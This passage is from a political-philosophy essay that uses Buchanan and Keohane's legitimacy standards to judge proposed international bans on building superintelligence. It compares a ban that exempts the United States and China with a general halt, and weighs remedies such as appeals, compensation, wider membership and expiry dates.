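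Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more. They expect a private company to build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If its makers could control it, one to ten people might have unrivalled economic or military power. To limit abuse of the agreement, they suggest multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

Their comparison applies only to a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which they do not expect anyone to build soon. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be a stronger reason for a ban, but not because it would help a dictator. Their answer also does not defend an exclusive ban, under which the American and Chinese governments could end up with both the monitoring powers and the superintelligence.

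### When an institution has the right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right when its officials are morally justified in making rules and the people subject to those rules have a reason to follow each one whether or not they like it. For example, a club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow a rule she thinks is silly. Legitimacy requires less than justice does, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions in the meantime.

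Their standard has three parts. First, democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution. A few may refuse, but the institution is presumed illegitimate without broad consent. Consent counts for less when a weak state had no realistic alternative, which they think is often true of membership of the World Trade Organization.

Second, the institution has to pass three tests:

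- It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence.
- It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do significantly better.
- It must broadly follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund was more lenient towards countries with powerful patrons. An AI ban that spared the enforcers' friends would have the same fault.

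Third, outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge the institution, and they must be able to challenge its goals and whom it answers to. Answering to somebody is not enough, since the World Bank has traditionally answered to its largest donors and so tends to act in their interests. The technical body in MIRI's draft would similarly answer to the two governments that fund it and appoint its head.

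Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Under the draft, either enforcer could veto an inspection of its own data centres, so other members would have similar grounds for suspicion.

Buchanan and Keohane would excuse some failures to meet their standard if the alternative were grim enough, nothing better were feasible, and the institution were able and willing to correct itself. Supporters of a ban would certainly claim this exception. The danger of extinction would satisfy the first condition, but supporters would still have to show that a broader council could not work and that the two powers would accept reform. Buchanan and Keohane also wrote their standard for institutions that mostly do not use force, so a body that could approve air strikes should presumably have to meet a higher one.

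Whether an institution has the right to rule is a separate question from whether people believe it does. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support. The signatories were self-selected, so their number is weak evidence of general opinion, and signing did not require a view on who should enforce the ban. A useful survey would ask people in India or France whether they would accept American and Chinese enforcement, and whether their answer depended on the enforcers stopping too. Even a large majority in favour would show only that people saw the enforcement as legitimate.

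### Making attackers answer for preventive force

Under Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force must first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It then presents its evidence to the Security Council, and agrees before attacking that an impartial body will judge its claims and conduct afterwards. The attacker faces sanctions if the attack proves unjustified, and the states that opposed it may face sanctions if it proves justified. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

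They anticipate that a strong state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so it could put the money in escrow with a third party until the review ended. To stop the attacker from vetoing the review, the Council could agree in advance that votes on the reviewers, their report and any penalties are procedural and therefore exempt from the veto. That agreement would be hard to get because each permanent member would be giving up some of its own protection.

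Steven Lee (2005) disputed this argument in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*. *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005) defended it, maintaining that an attack could be justified if states decided on it through an appropriate process. A good process should make unjustified attacks rarer, but it is harder to see how a process alone could make it right to kill technicians who have threatened nobody. The defence therefore still depends on premise 2 and on how serious the danger is.

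The scheme would work only partly for AI. Reviewers could establish whether a training run took place, how large it was and whether the attacker tried milder measures, but they might never learn whether the finished model would have been dangerous. If a state blocked an attack and an uncontrolled superintelligence followed, there might be nobody left to impose sanctions. China would also have no place in a coalition of democracies, so the fallback would suit Washington much better than it would suit a joint enterprise with China.

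### The two designs under these standards

| Standard | The powers exempt themselves | The powers stop as well |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Hard to get, because they would accept lasting inferiority | Easier to get, though many would want a say in later changes |
| Human rights | Depends on how the powers enforce the ban | Also depends on enforcement, with monitoring in the enforcers' countries too |
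| Benefit | Leaves the largest projects running | Stops the largest projects if both powers comply |
| Integrity | Weak, because the enforcers build what they call too dangerous | Stronger, unless they cheat or spare their friends |
| Openness to outsiders | Little, because the enforcers have projects to hide | More, but MIRI's draft gives other members only part of the findings |
| Accountability for force | The enforcers profit from an attack and judge it themselves | They profit less, but can still block findings against themselves |

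A general halt does better on most of these standards, though MIRI's version would need major changes to do well on the last two. The main defense of an exclusive ban would be to show that the enforcers' own projects are far safer than anyone else's. They may be, but American agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which counts against that claim for the United States.

### A careful democracy that wants to catch up

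Suppose the minister's country is a democracy with independent inspectors and a well-guarded data centre, and it wants to train a model no more capable than those the United States and China already have.

If Washington and Beijing exempt themselves from a ban, their case for stopping another state's model is weak, because they can hardly call it intolerable while running one like it. They could still argue that another copy gives thieves another target, and that the state's engineers would learn how to build something more powerful. These concerns justify asking the state to accept inspections and a limit on its next training run, but not imposing an embargo before it has refused those terms.

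Under a general halt that also bound the two governments, they could tell her that an exception for her would bring requests from twenty other countries, and that inspectors cannot be sure in advance that a new model will be no better than the old one. This answer is reasonable if she can use the existing models on the same terms as their own companies. Otherwise, the rule mostly preserves their lead.

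Changing one fact at a time changes the answer:

- If her model would be far more capable than any other, nobody knows whether her safeguards would work. Strong pressure is then easier to justify, provided that the enforcers are not building the same thing.
- If her safeguards are poor, the enforcers should first offer to help improve them. She would need a good reason to refuse.
- If her government is a dictatorship with the same safeguards, the run is no more dangerous in itself. Its refusal to consent counts for less on Buchanan and Keohane's view, and without a free press outsiders have less reason to believe in the safeguards. Its citizens would still lose whatever the model could have done for them.
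- If she had freely joined the agreement, she would have a reason to comply even if she thought the run harmless. If she joined only to keep her country supplied with ordinary chips, that reason is much weaker.
- If the enforcers only refuse to sell her more chips, they need much less evidence than they would to bomb the ones she has.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Changes to the design could answer some of the objections:

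| Remedy | Objection it mainly answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | The enforcers create the risk | Both must give up their lead |
| Shared benefits | Poorer states lose development | The providers can cut off access |
| Independent findings | Error and self-interest | Governments must share secret evidence |
| Appeal | Error and domination | Slow when a training run takes days |
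| Compensation | Error and lost development | Cannot undo deaths |
| Wider membership | Lack of consent and domination | More governments can block action |
| Expiry date | Domination and permanent emergency powers | States may prepare to build when it ends |

Waiting for the result of an appeal would take too long, but an appeal achieves little if the enforcers have already destroyed the data centre. Shutting it down temporarily during the appeal partly avoids this problem. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 2,000 chips in the minister's data centre would cost about $62.5 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, a two-month shutdown would waste about $2 million. Idle staff and lost customers would add to the loss, but the enforcers could easily put the total in escrow. If the minister won, she would get the money and resume training. The enforcers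 would still need either her cooperation or control over her chips, so a shutdown would not stop a government determined to continue.

Someone also has to hear complaints from people with little diplomatic influence. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane (2015) proposed an ombudsperson who would investigate complaints about drone strikes and could start the process of compensating people whom a state had wrongly targeted. An AI agreement could give researchers and companies the same recourse. The penalties for misuse of force in MIRI's draft include sanctions and the surrender of AI hardware, but not compensation for victims.

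Equal limits would do the most to make a ban fairer, but they would not end domination, because two governments that obeyed their own rule could still impose it on everyone else. Adding more states to the council would address that problem better. If every new member had a veto, though, the council might never agree to act, so most decisions would have to pass by some kind of majority. The United States and China would then have to accept that other states could sometimes outvote them.

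Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until conditions such as a long record of solving safety problems were met, but the two governments would decide when that had happened. An expiry date would force them to persuade others that the danger remained. Renewing the ban could require a majority vote of the members outside the council, which would give excluded states a real say. If the danger was still obvious, those members would have good reason to renew it.
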